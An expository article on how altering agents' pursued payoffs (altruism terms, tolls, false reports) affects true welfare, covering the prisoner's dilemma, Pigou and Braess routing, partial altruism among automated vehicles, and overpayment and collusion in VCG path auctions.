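# Altered payoffs and true welfare in multi-agent systems

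## Pursued payoffs, true payoffs and total welfare

A multi-agent system is a group of decision-makers whose choices affect one another, such as drivers on the same roads, firms in an auction or software agents drawing on one budget. Each agent pursues some quantity, like a short journey, a profit or a numerical reward, and the combined result can be bad for all of them. One remedy is to change what the agents pursue. For example, a government charges a toll, or an engineer rewrites a reward function. Sometimes the change has a private motive, as when an owner instructs a bidding program to act as though the goods were worth less than they are. The agents' new behaviour may leave the group better or worse off. Telling which takes care, because the change alters both the behaviour and the numbers one would naturally use to measure the result.

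This section takes most of its terms from game theory. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, described a game as a set of players, a finite set of strategies for each player, and a payment to every player for each combination of strategies. That payment is the player's payoff, a number that is higher when the outcome is better for that player. The paper also introduced what economists now call a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, give a test for it, which is whether any player would want to reconsider if all the players announced their strategies at the same time.

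A payoff need not be monetary or selfish. The *true payoff* is what an outcome is worth to an agent before anyone alters what the agent pursues. The *pursued payoff* is the quantity the agent maximises, which can differ from the true payoff. Equilibrium depends only on pursued payoffs, because agents choose according to them.

Many agents act for another person or firm, which economists call the *principal*. The true payoff is then the principal's. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the rewards that agents receive, the utility that users get from those rewards, and the welfare of the whole group. In one of its examples, two commuters choose between a taxi, which costs 20 and takes 10 units of time, and a train, which costs 5 and takes 30. An agent told to minimize the fare will always take the train, even if its principal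 would pay the extra 15 to arrive sooner.

*Total welfare* is the sum of true payoffs over everyone who counts.

### A prisoner's dilemma with an added term

The best-known example of a bad equilibrium is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story about two prisoners that gave it its name. Two players, Anna and Ben, each choose to cooperate or defect. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) build the payoffs from two rules: a player who defects gains 1, and a player who cooperates gives the other player 3. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0.

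Whatever Ben does, Anna earns one more by defecting (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). A choice that beats every alternative no matter what the others do is *strictly dominant*. Defection is strictly dominant for Ben too, so both defect and their total is 2, though it would have been 6 if both had cooperated.

The problem is an *externality*, the effect of one agent's choice on the payoffs of others. Anna's defection raises her payoff by 1 and lowers Ben's by 3, but her payoff doesn't include his loss. The same happens in larger groups. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained learning agents in a simulated orchard where each apple is worth 1 to whoever picks it. A patch regrows more slowly the fewer apples remain on it, and never recovers once picked bare. Groups of two to four agents kept the orchard going, but groups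 of five to seven stripped it. The picker keeps the whole apple while everyone shares the loss from slower regrowth, so the picker's share of that loss shrinks as the group grows.

A common measure of the damage is the *price of anarchy*, which *Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009) defines as the ratio between the worst Nash equilibrium and the best possible outcome. The paper uses costs, but for payoffs the best outcome usually goes on top, so that a larger number still means more waste. Anna and Ben's game has a price of anarchy of 6/2 = 3.

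Now alter what the players pursue. Let each add to their own payoff a share *a* of the other's:

pursued payoff = own true payoff + *a* × the other's true payoff

If Ben cooperates, Anna gets 3 + 3*a* from cooperating and 4 + 0 from defecting, so she prefers to cooperate when 3*a* > 1. If Ben defects, she gets 0 + 4*a* from cooperating and 1 + *a* from defecting, so she again prefers to cooperate when 3*a* > 1. The two conditions agree because defecting always raises her own payoff by 1 and lowers Ben's by 3. Cooperation is therefore strictly dominant when *a* > 1/3. At *a* = 1/3, both players are indifferent and all four outcomes are Nash equilibria. To use 1/3 as the threshold, we assume that the players settle ties in favour of cooperating.

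| Choices (Anna, Ben) | True payoffs | True total | Pursued payoffs at *a* = 1/3 | Pursued total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 4, 4 | 8 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 4 | 4 | 4/3, 4 | 16/3 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4, 0 | 4 | 4, 4/3 | 16/3 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 2 | 4/3, 4/3 | 8/3 |

Before the change, the players defected and their true payoffs added up to 2. Afterwards they cooperate and their true payoffs add up to 6, a real gain of 4 that comes entirely from the change in behaviour. Their pursued payoffs add up to 8, but it would be a mistake to report a gain of 6, because the extra 2 come from the altered scale. Ben's 3 is counted once as his own payoff, and a third of it is counted again as part of Anna's. Anna's 3 is counted in the same way.

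This double counting multiplies the total for every outcome, including bad ones, by 1 + *a*. If *a* is 1/4, which is too small to change either player's choice, both still defect and the true total stays at 2, but the pursued total rises from 2 to 2.5. Similarly, if the players already cooperate, raising *a* from 1/3 to 1 increases the pursued total from 8 to 12, while the true total stays at 6.

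How far the pursued total exceeds the true total also depends on how the model expresses altruism. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add a fraction of total welfare to each player's own payoff. In Anna and Ben's game, the tipping point is then a fraction of 1/2, and mutual cooperation has a pursued total of 12. Willis and colleagues have the players hand over part of what they earn. When each keeps three quarters and gives the other a quarter, they are at the same tipping point, but the pursued total for mutual cooperation is 6. The same incentives and choices can therefore produce a pursued total of 6, 8 or 12. Apt and Schäfer prove that several such models of altruism can be converted into one another, and that dividing all the payoffs by the right constant restores the true total without changing anyone's behaviour.

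That repair works because both players have the same *a*. If only Anna's payoff includes the added term, with *a* = 1/2, Ben still defects, but Anna prefers to cooperate because this gives her a pursued payoff of 2, against 1.5 for defecting. Compared with the original game, her pursued payoff doubles from 1 to 2, while her true payoff falls from 1 to 0. Ben's true payoff rises from 1 to 4, which raises the true total from 2 to 4. Someone who looked only at pursued payoffs would wrongly conclude that Anna gained too.

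In *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) have players act on a perceived cost that mixes their own cost with everyone's. They still calculate the price of anarchy from the original costs, arguing that a system's performance does not depend on how individuals perceive it. They add that when all players are equally altruistic and the social cost is simply the sum of the players' costs, using perceived costs would give the same ratio, because the same scale factor appears in the numerator and denominator and cancels.

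### Why the sum, and what it takes for granted

Most of the literature measures welfare by the unweighted sum, which gives each agent's gain the same weight. This is useful when payments are involved, because a *transfer* moves payoff from one party to another without changing the sum. If the sum changes, somebody's behaviour must have changed or something other than a transfer must have happened.

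The sum of payoffs is not the only measure of welfare. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, in the paper that introduced the price of anarchy, used the expected load on the busiest link of a network as their social cost. Another option is to use the payoff of the worst-off person, a rule called maximin. Maximin and the sum can rank outcomes differently. When Anna alone became altruistic, the sum doubled, but the worst-off person's payoff fell from 1 to 0.

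A more basic assumption is that the payoffs can be added at all. Christian List explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* that ranking outcomes by their sum requires a common unit for comparing one person's gain with another's loss. If all of Ben's payoffs are multiplied by ten, he behaves exactly as before, because 40 still beats 30 and 10 still beats 0. But mutual cooperation now totals 33, and the outcome in which Anna cooperates and Ben exploits her totals 40, so the outcome with the highest total has changed even though neither player's preferences have. Money can supply the common unit if a dollar is worth about the same to everyone, which is a fair approximation among similar firms and a poor one between a rich household and a struggling one. The rewards of artificial agents share a scale only if the people who wrote them made sure of it.

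The price of anarchy also requires payoffs to have a meaningful zero. Adding 10 to every payoff in the original game leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged but lowers the ratio from 3 to 26/22, or about 1.18. Delays and monetary costs usually have a meaningful zero, but payoffs chosen to make an example tidy do not.

### Questions for every case

Altered payoffs turn up in road pricing, auctions, machine learning and electricity markets, and the same questions apply in each:

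- Who alters the payoff?
- Is the change a transfer, an added term or a false report?
- Whose payoffs count?
- In which payoffs does one measure welfare?

A public authority, a designer, an owner, another agent or the agent itself may alter the payoff, and who does so affects which payoffs are the true ones. *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, by Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, compares the engineer with the legislator. Antitrust law adds penalties to the goals that firms already have, whereas an engineer who builds agents from scratch can choose everything they pursue. In the engineer's case, the good of the system is whatever the engineer set out to achieve, and an agent's own reward does not count as welfare in its own right.

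The example of Anna and Ben showed that a transfer preserves the total, while an added term inflates it. A false report instead leaves the agent's own preferences unchanged and alters the information that a procedure, such as an auction or a vote, takes as its input. List gives an example with fifteen voters and four options, in which each voter's ranking gives 4 points to the first choice and 1 to the last. With honest ballots, option *z* beats option *x* by 52 points to 51. One voter prefers *x* to *z* but likes *y* best of all. By falsely ranking *x* first and *z* last, this voter makes *x* win by 52 to 51. Option *z* is still ahead on the honest rankings, so anyone who took the ballots at face value would wrongly conclude that the group had got its favourite.

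The choice of whose payoffs to count matters most when money comes from outside. Suppose a sponsor pays Anna and Ben 2 each for cooperating. Cooperation becomes strictly dominant (5 against 4 if the other player cooperates, 2 against 1 if the other defects), and the players end up with 10 between them. The sponsor loses 4, so the total including the sponsor is 6, the same as when the players cooperated out of altruism.

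Welfare is by default measured in the true payoffs, for the reasons shown by the prisoner's dilemma, though philosophers and economists dispute which payoffs should count once agents can change them. The difficulty arises even with human players. Holt and Roth report that people in experiments often manage to cooperate where the equilibrium has them defect, and that in bargaining experiments they often care about fairness as much as about their own earnings. If Anna cared about Ben before anyone changed the game, then the 3 in the table was never her whole true payoff, and an analyst who counts only the money mismeasures her welfare.

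## Tolls and altruistic drivers on road networks

A driver who joins a busy road slows down everyone already on it, but notices only her own delay. In 1920 the English economist Arthur Pigou proposed charging drivers for the delay they cause others. Such a toll changes what drivers pursue, and so does programming a self-driving car to consider other people's journeys. On a simple network the two produce the same traffic, but their effects differ when nobody gets the toll money back or when only some drivers respond.

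A driver's true payoff here is the negative of her travel time, so the best outcome has the lowest total travel time. Tolls are expressed in hours, which assumes that everyone would pay the same amount to save an hour.

### Pigou's two roads

Suppose a large population of drivers, whose total size is set to 1, travels between two towns. A wide road always takes 1 hour, and a narrow road takes *x* hours when a share *x* of the drivers use it. No single driver noticeably affects traffic, so a Nash equilibrium is a pattern in which nobody could save time by switching roads. Transport researchers call it a Wardrop equilibrium, after John Wardrop, who described it in 1952.

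The narrow road is quicker than the wide one whenever anyone stays off it. Everyone therefore ends up on the narrow road, each journey takes 1 hour, and the total is 1. To find the best split, write the total travel time as

*x* · *x* + (1 − *x*) · 1

Total travel time is smallest where its derivative, 2*x* − 1, equals zero, at *x* = 1/2. Half the drivers then spend half an hour on the road and the other half spend an hour, for a total of 3/4. The price of anarchy is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that it never exceeds 4/3 on any network with linear delays, meaning delays of the form *ax* + *b*.

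The right toll follows from the same kind of calculation. If a road takes *l*(*x*) hours when it carries traffic *x*, its drivers spend *x* · *l*(*x*) hours in total. A little more traffic raises that total at the rate

*l*(*x*) + *x* · *l*′(*x*)

The term *l*(*x*) is the newcomer's own travel time, which she already takes into account. The other term, *x* · *l*′(*x*), is the externality. Here *l*′(*x*) is how much the road slows down per unit of extra traffic, and *x* is the amount of traffic delayed. The *marginal-cost toll* charges her exactly the externality.

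On the narrow road this toll is *x*, and on the wide road it is zero. Drivers compare 2*x* with 1, so the traffic settles at *x* = 1/2. A fixed toll of half an hour on the narrow road would produce the same split. The method works on any network, because in the best traffic pattern routes in use have the same marginal cost, and no unused route has a lower one. Otherwise, moving a few drivers to another route would reduce the total travel time. The toll makes drivers face the marginal cost of their route, so in the best pattern no driver gains by switching.

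### Whether the toll counts as a cost

The drivers on the narrow road now travel for half an hour and pay a toll worth another half hour, while those on the wide road travel for an hour and pay no toll. If the toll money is lost to the drivers, each driver's burden is still 1, because the toll cancels the whole saving in travel time. But if the authority divides the revenue of 1/4 equally among all the drivers, each driver's burden falls to 3/4. The refund doesn't weaken the incentive, because drivers receive it whichever road they take.

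The toll is a transfer, so it leaves the total unchanged as long as the total includes whoever receives the money. This doesn't hold when no one receives the toll. In *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?*, Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005) consider cases where refunds are impractical, or where the toll is something like waiting time, which can't be returned. They therefore judge the outcome by travel time and tolls together, and prove that marginal-cost tolls never help by this measure on a network with linear delays.

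Their proof starts with a delay of *ax* + *b*, to which the toll adds another *ax*, so each driver faces 2*ax* + *b*. If only half the traffic used the tolled network, spread over the roads in the same proportions as the original untolled traffic, each road would carry half as much as before. Since the congestion term has doubled, every driver would face her old cost. Adding the other half of the traffic can't lower anyone's cost, so drivers bear at least the cost they bore without tolls. The result extends to delays of the form *axᵖ* + *b* if *p* is the same on every road. Cole and colleagues found an exception among networks whose delays rise in sudden steps, but they regard it as contrived.

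Other tolls can reduce the combined burden even when the money is lost. The standard example is Braess's paradox, in which an extra road makes everybody's journey longer. Drivers can go through a northern or a southern junction. The northern route begins with a road that takes *x* hours, where *x* is the fraction of drivers using it, and ends with one that takes 1 hour. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. A shortcut from the northern junction to the southern one takes no time at all. In equilibrium everyone takes the first northern road, the shortcut and the last southern road, which takes 2 hours. A toll equivalent to half an hour on the shortcut is enough to make drivers split evenly between the northern and southern routes. Each journey then takes an hour and a half, and nobody pays the toll because nobody uses the shortcut.

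Marginal-cost tolls would produce the same traffic in this network, but they are charged on the two roads that get congested. Every driver uses one of those roads and pays a toll equivalent to half an hour, which brings her travel time plus toll back up to 2 hours. Drivers can therefore keep all of the improvement in travel time or lose all of it to tolls, depending on where the authority puts them.

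A toll high enough to deter every driver has the same effect as closing the road. Cole and colleagues show that on networks with linear delays, closing the right roads works as well as any set of tolls, and neither can cut the combined burden by more than a factor of 4/3. With arbitrary delays, the largest possible factor is half the number of junctions, rounded down. Tolls achieve this full reduction on some networks where closing roads doesn't help at all.

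Instead of charging a toll, a designer might slow a road down. In *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012), the designer must choose the added delays before knowing how many drivers will come, and the delays count as a real cost. If the designer made Pigou's narrow road take 2*x* hours, the drivers would split evenly, which is optimal for the original roads. But every journey would still take an hour, so nobody would be better off.

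### Drivers who count the delay they cause

In this literature, an altruistic driver chooses routes by *l*(*x*) + *x* · *l*′(*x*), the cost that a tolled driver faces, but pays no toll. On Pigou's roads, altruistic drivers split evenly for the same reason tolled drivers do, and the total travel time is 3/4. Their pursued costs still add up to 1, because each driver on the narrow road counts half an hour of other people's delay on top of her own half hour. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the excess comes from double counting, and no one bears it.

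Altruism divides the gain less evenly than a refunded toll does. The refund brought every driver's burden down to 3/4, whereas altruists on the wide road still spend an hour and those on the narrow road spend half an hour. A person who truly cares about the others may not mind this inequality, but a passenger whose car's manufacturer chose altruism for her might, since her own true payoff is a short journey.

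*Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) is motivated by self-driving cars. A planner who could set every vehicle's goals would make them all altruistic, because the resulting equilibrium is optimal on any network. But such cars would share the roads with ordinary drivers for a long time.

This causes no problem on Pigou's roads. Suppose that a quarter of the drivers are altruistic. They all take the wide road because they count the narrow road as 2*x*, which exceeds 1 when more than half the traffic is on it. The selfish drivers take the narrow road and each spend 3/4 of an hour. The total is 1/4 + 9/16 = 13/16, compared with 1 when every driver is selfish. The total falls to 3/4 when half the drivers are altruistic, and stays there if more are.

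### How partial altruism can do harm

Brown uses the *perversity index* to measure the damage that a mixed population can do. The index is the total travel time when some drivers are altruistic divided by the total when all of them are selfish, in the worst case over a class of networks. An index of 1 means that the altruists never increase total travel time.

Brown's theorem covers series-parallel networks, which one can build by repeatedly joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. The delays are polynomials of degree at most *p*, so *p* = 1 gives linear delays and a higher *p* allows roads that clog up more abruptly. If *s* is the selfish share of the traffic, the index is

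- 1 + *ps* when *s* is at most 1/2
- 1 + *p*(1 − *s*) when *s* is more than 1/2

The harm is therefore worst at an even split, where the index is 1 + *p*/2. For linear delays the index is 1.5, which is higher than 4/3, the highest price of anarchy that selfish drivers alone can produce. The gap widens as *p* grows, because the index rises in proportion to *p* while the selfish price of anarchy rises only in proportion to *p*/log *p*.

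Three parallel roads are enough to reach the bound. In a version with linear delays, the detour always takes 2 hours, the bridge takes 2*x* hours when it carries a share *x* of all the traffic, and the bypass always takes 1 hour. Half of the drivers have lorries, which may not use the bypass, and the other half have cars, which may use all three roads.

| Who is altruistic | Lorry drivers | Car drivers | Total travel time |
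|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Bridge, 1 hour | Bypass, 1 hour | 1 |
| Lorry drivers only | Detour, 2 hours | Bridge, 1 hour | 1.5 |
| Everybody | Bridge, 1 hour | Bypass, 1 hour | 1 |

When everyone is selfish, the lorries fill the bridge until crossing it takes an hour, and the cars have nothing to gain by leaving the bypass. If the lorry drivers are altruistic and half of the traffic is on the bridge, they count 1 hour for their own journey and 1 hour for the delay they impose on others. This equals the 2 hours of the detour, so they are willing to take it. But as lorries leave the bridge, cars from the bypass replace them, because the bridge would otherwise be faster. The bridge stays as crowded as before, so each lorry driver loses an hour without saving anyone else time.

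The lorry drivers are indifferent between the two roads in this example, but the harm doesn't depend on how they settle the tie. If the detour takes 1.99 hours, they strictly prefer it and the total is still 1.495. For higher degrees, if the bridge takes (2*x*)*ᵖ* hours and the detour takes *p* + 1 hours, the same reasoning gives a total of 1 + *p*/2.

The altruists bear all of the loss. This is true of series-parallel networks in general. Brown's proof uses an earlier result that the selfish drivers' combined travel time is no higher in mixed traffic than when everybody is selfish. If the altruists are automated vehicles, the loss falls on their passengers.

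Full altruism avoids the problem because everyone then weighs delays in the same way. If the car drivers are altruistic too, they count 4*x* hours for the bridge, half of it for other people's delay. When the lorries leave, cars move onto the bridge only until it carries a quarter of the traffic. A lorry driver on the detour then counts 1 hour for the bridge against 2 for the detour, so she goes back, and as the lorries return, the cars move back to the bypass. More generally, in an equilibrium of altruists, no small shift of traffic would reduce total travel time. If delays are convex, meaning that they never rise less steeply as traffic grows, a pattern that no small shift can improve is the best one overall.

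The increase in total travel time also depends on the rule that keeps lorries off the bypass. If they could use it, the altruistic lorry drivers would choose its 1 hour over the detour's 2, and the total would stay at 1. Hill and Brown (2024) prove in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* that turning selfish drivers into altruists never raises the total travel time when every driver may use every route of a series-parallel network. Brown's bound is therefore less alarming for ordinary cars, but it is still a reason for concern about any fleet that may use only some of the roads.

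Tolls have the same problem when some drivers ignore them, for instance because an employer pays. Drivers who respond to the toll then behave like the altruists, and the rest behave like the selfish drivers, so Brown's bound applies here too. In practice, drivers also differ in how strongly they respond. Brown and Marden (2019), in *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?*, give each driver a sensitivity to tolls, which depends on how much an hour is worth to her, and assume that the authority doesn't know these sensitivities. They prove that if a tolling rule ignores the network's layout and reduces total travel time on some networks, it must increase total travel time on others.

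### Traffic that is partly automated

Worst-case results for whole classes of networks are of limited use to a planner concerned with one city. Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, instead study what happens on a given network when a share of the cars become automated and altruistic while human drivers remain selfish. They assume delays of the form *kxⁿ* + *b*, with the same *n* for every road. Traffic engineers commonly use a formula of this form.

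They show that altruism has no effect on networks where every route takes the same time when empty, because altruistic cars then rank the routes as selfish drivers do. The marginal cost multiplies the congestion part of the delay by *n* + 1 and leaves the fixed part unchanged, so when the fixed parts are equal the order of the routes can't change. Travel time improves or stays the same if the automated cars replace human drivers without adding human drivers to any route. This condition always holds when the network is a chain of junctions with parallel roads between each junction and the next.

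Automated cars can increase total travel time on more complex networks, even if every car may use every road. Yi and Wei simulated Braess's network with an added direct road from start to finish. With one set of delays, total travel time fell overall as the automated share grew. They then changed the direct road so that it took 18.3 units of time when empty, compared with about 13.9 for the routes people were using. Total travel time then rose until roughly 5% of the cars were automated.

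In this example, the altruistic calculation goes wrong because it leaves out the selfish drivers' response. A car that switches to the direct road loses about 4.41 units of time. If nobody else changed routes, the switch would save the other drivers 4.89 units in total, so an altruistic car makes it. But the selfish drivers do change routes, which reduces the saving to 4.38, slightly less than the car loses. The same mechanism operates in the bridge example, but its effect here is much milder. At its peak, the total delay is less than 0.1% above its starting level. The example shows that a small altruistic fleet can do harm even without restricted access, but it gives no reason to expect much harm.

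When delays are convex, central control of the cars does not by itself improve the outcome. Yi and Wei prove that a controller who routes the whole fleet to minimise total travel time ends up with the same equilibria as cars that each decide for themselves. The controller in their model chooses at the same moment as the human drivers and takes their routes as given. It would help if the controller chose first and anticipated the drivers' response. In the lorry example, a dispatcher who foresaw that cars would fill the bridge would keep the lorries on it, and the total would stay at 1.

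*When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) studies a controller with this foresight. The setting is a weaving ramp, a stretch of highway where an entrance lies just before an exit, so vehicles joining and leaving must cross paths. Through traffic in the outer lane can stay there and accept the disruption, or move to the inner lane, which takes some time and carries some risk. The controller chooses lanes for the automated cars, and the human drivers then respond selfishly.

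In this model, a larger automated share never increases total delay, because a controller with more cars can always have the extra ones drive as humans would. Delay stays flat over whole ranges of the automated share and drops only at certain thresholds. A city that saw no benefit from a small trial could therefore be in one of these flat ranges, and it would learn little from the trial about what a larger fleet could do.

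### When each driver is large enough to matter

So far no single driver has had a noticeable effect on the traffic. With a handful of drivers, or a few companies that each control many vehicles, one decision changes everybody's delay. Chen and colleagues study this case with linear delays. Each player minimises (1 − α) times their own cost plus α times the total cost, so α = 0 is complete selfishness and α = 1 is complete altruism. When all players share the same α, the price of anarchy is

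(5 + 4α) / (2 + α)

The price of anarchy rises from 5/2 when everyone is selfish to 3 when everyone is altruistic. Caragiannis and colleagues had already proved that it can't exceed 3, and Chen and colleagues give a simple example that reaches this bound.

The example has three drivers. At α = 1, each driver has a main road and a side road. Travel time on a main road is 2 hours multiplied by the number of drivers on it, and on a side road it is 1 hour multiplied by the number of drivers. Each driver can take her own two roads, or a long route over both of the other drivers' main roads and one of their side roads. If all three use their own roads, each journey takes 2 + 1 = 3 hours, and the total is 9. If all three take the long route, every main road carries two drivers, and each journey takes 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 hours. The total is then 27, three times the optimum.

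If everyone is taking the long route and one driver goes back to her own roads, her journey shortens from 9 hours to only 8, because her main road then carries all three drivers. One of the others loses an hour, and the third notices no difference. The total remains at 27 hours, so an altruist has no reason to switch. A selfish driver would switch, because using her own roads is strictly dominant for her. Selfish drivers therefore always reach the optimum in this network, while altruists can get stuck at three times the optimal total travel time. If the main roads take 1.9 hours per driver instead of 2, the altruists strictly prefer to stay on the long route.

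The altruists would do better if all three switched together, but an equilibrium only requires that none of them gains by switching alone. An altruist refuses any move that hurts the others more than it helps her, even if it would have started the group towards a better outcome. Altruism therefore adds bad equilibria, but it can also add good ones. Chen and colleagues show that the total cost of the best equilibrium is at most 2/(1 + α) times the optimum, a bound that falls from 2 to 1 as altruism increases. Whether altruism is worth having depends on which equilibrium the players reach, and it is much less risky when a designer can steer them towards a good one.

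The pattern also depends on the choices available. If all players choose from the same set of parallel roads and each settles on one road, the price of anarchy falls from 4/3 to 1 as the share of fully altruistic players grows. If players instead choose their road at random, total travel time at equilibrium can be almost twice the optimum, however altruistic the players are.

Altruism does the most damage when players divide the cost of a facility equally among its users. The price of anarchy is then *n*/(1 − α) for *n* players, which grows without limit as α approaches 1. Suppose everyone is sharing an expensive facility when a cheap one would serve them all. A player who switches to the cheap one alone makes the group pay for both, so the more she cares about the group, the less willing she is to switch.

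An altruist may even get a higher true payoff than if she were selfish, because the others respond to her. Azad and Musacchio (2011), in *Unilateral Altruism in Network Routing Games with Atomic Players*, consider two large players, such as haulage companies, in different towns. Each sends one unit of traffic to the same destination. Each has a local road to the destination, and a pair of slow cross roads connects the towns. Suppose a cross road takes 1 hour. A local road takes no time until it is almost full, but it takes 0.1 hours at one unit of traffic and 0.2 hours at 1.001 units.

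It would be best for each company to use only its own road, which would give each a total travel time (traffic multiplied by time) of 0.1. But a selfish company can clear the congestion on its own road by sending a small part of its traffic through the other town. The other company retaliates, and they continue until each sends almost half of its traffic the long way round and has a total travel time of about 0.6.

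Suppose that one company gives more weight to the other's delay than to its own. It keeps all of its traffic on its local road and doesn't retaliate. The selfish company then needs to divert only a thousandth of its traffic to clear its own road, and has no reason to send more. The altruist's true cost falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and its rival's falls to almost nothing. With steeper local roads and slower cross roads, the altruist's gain can be arbitrarily large. Azad and Musacchio stress that this works only if the rival believes that the altruist won't retaliate. Owners who profit from giving their agents false goals also need their commitment to be credible.

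## Buying a path through a network with payments that reward truthful reports

A road authority can calculate a marginal-cost toll by measuring how much a road slows down as traffic grows. A buyer who needs a route through a network of privately owned links has less information, because only each link's owner knows what it costs to carry the traffic. If the buyer pays owners whatever they ask, the owners have a reason to exaggerate their costs. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG, sets payments so that no owner acting alone can gain by misreporting its cost. William Vickrey proposed the first version in 1961, and Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the idea to public goods in the early 1970s.

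### Why truthful reporting is a dominant strategy

A *mechanism* is a procedure that collects reports from agents and turns them into a decision and a set of payments. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, defines VCG by two rules. The mechanism chooses the outcome with the highest total of reported values, where a cost counts as a negative value. It then pays each agent the sum of the other agents' reported values for that outcome, minus a term *h* that depends only on the others' reports. If the result is negative, the agent pays. An agent's pursued payoff, including the payment, is therefore

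own true value + others' reported values − *h*

The agent can't change *h*, so it wants the outcome that maximises the sum of the first two terms. The mechanism maximises the sum of all the reported values. If the agent reports truthfully, these two sums are the same, and no false report can lead to an outcome the agent likes better. This holds whether or not the others are honest, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. It is only weakly dominant, because some false reports may do equally well, and this matters once agents collude.

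If the others are honest too, the first two terms add up to total welfare. *h* is usually set to the highest total the others could have reached without the agent, so the agent's payoff equals its marginal contribution.

When a seller uses VCG for a single item, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, the winner bids 10, the highest losing bid is 8, and the winner pays 8. The item would have been worth 8 to the loser, so the winner pays for the externality they impose, as a driver does with a marginal-cost toll.

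### Thirteen for a path that costs five

Suppose a buyer needs to send traffic between two points. Route A has two links with separate owners, whose true costs are 2 and 3. Route B costs 9. If everyone reports truthfully, VCG chooses route A, and each owner on it receives the cost of the best route without their link, minus the reported cost of the other link on route A:

- the owner whose cost is 2 receives 9 − 3 = 6
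- the owner whose cost is 3 receives 9 − 2 = 7

Each payment is also the highest cost that the owner could have reported without losing to route B. If the first owner reports 5 instead of 2, route A still wins and the payment is still 6. Reporting 7 would raise route A's total to 10, so the buyer would choose route B and the owner would lose a profit of 4.

Each owner makes a profit of 4 because removing either link would raise the total cost from 5 to 9. The buyer therefore pays for the same saving of 4 twice, for a total of 5 + 4 + 4 = 13, which is more than the cost of route B.

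The outcome is efficient in total cost, since the traffic takes the route that uses the fewest resources and the payments are transfers, but it is expensive for the buyer. Karlin, Kempe and Tamir explain in *Beyond VCG* that economists traditionally worried little about overpayment because they pictured the buyer as a central authority pursuing the common good. A private buyer, however, wants to pay as little as possible for the path.

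The two judgements are connected if the buyer can walk away. Suppose the path is worth 10 to the buyer. Buying it creates a total gain of 10 − 5 = 5, because the owners gain 8 and the buyer loses 3. A buyer who foresaw this loss would not hold the auction, and the total gain of 5 would be lost.

To measure overpayment, Karlin and colleagues compare VCG's total payment with a benchmark based on an auction that pays each owner's bid. On this network, the owners of route A would raise their bids until they totaled 9, the cost of route B. VCG pays 13, about 1.44 times as much. The ratio is higher on routes with more links, because every owner collects the full difference in cost between the two routes. If route A had ten links that each cost nothing, VCG would pay 90, while the benchmark would still be 9.

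Overpayment also depends on what the buyer needs. A buyer might want links that connect every town in a region instead of a route between two of them. Karlin and colleagues prove that VCG then never pays more than the benchmark, provided no single link is indispensable. Another single link can replace each link the buyer chooses, whereas losing one link of a route may force the buyer to replace the whole route.

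### The price of truthfulness

Other truthful mechanisms also overpay for paths. Elkind, Sahai and Steiglitz prove in *Frugality in Path Auctions* that on any network with two separate routes, some set of costs forces every such mechanism to pay well above the true cost. The mechanism may have to pay the cost of the cheaper route plus, for each link, half the difference in cost between the two routes.

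Their argument is easiest to follow with two routes of ten links each, P and Q. Every link costs 1, except for one link on each route that costs 2. Each route has ten versions, one for each position of the expensive link, so there are 100 ways to pair a version of P with a version of Q. One route loses in every pairing, so at least one of the 20 versions must lose at least five of its ten pairings. Suppose it is a version of Q.

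If every cost on P is now reduced to 1, P still wins, because under a truthful mechanism an owner can't lose by reporting a lower cost. At least five owners on P could have reported 2 and still won. If their cost were 2, they would need a payment of at least 2. A truthful mechanism can't make a winner's payment depend on the winner's own report, so it must also pay these owners at least 2 when they report 1. The buyer therefore pays at least 15 for a route that costs 10, although the alternative costs only 11. VCG would pay 20.

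A buyer can often pay less than under VCG by giving up some efficiency. Karlin and colleagues design a truthful mechanism whose worst-case overpayment is within a constant factor of the best possible on any given network. On some networks, VCG's worst-case overpayment is larger than this mechanism's by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of links. Elkind and colleagues consider a buyer who knows the probability distribution of each link's cost. Under several natural distributions, the buyer pays on average at most a logarithmic factor more than the true cost with the cheapest mechanism, but about √*n* times the true cost with VCG on a network of size *n*.

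These savings require the buyer to sometimes choose the more expensive route. Under weak assumptions, VCG is the only mechanism that makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy, always chooses the efficient outcome, and neither charges nor pays the losers. Ausubel and Milgrom present this theorem, which is due to Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont and to Bengt Holmström.

### Owners who coordinate their reports

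If both owners on route A instead report a cost of 0, route A still wins and each owner receives 9 − 0 = 9. The bill rises from 13 to 18 and their joint profit from 8 to 13, while the true cost remains 5. Bachrach, Key and Zadimoghaddam (2016), in *Collusion in VCG Path Procurement Auctions*, give a similar example with three links, in which the owners' pay rises from 6 to 12. They prove that reporting 0 is the best plan for colluders on the cheapest route if the next-best route uses none of their links.

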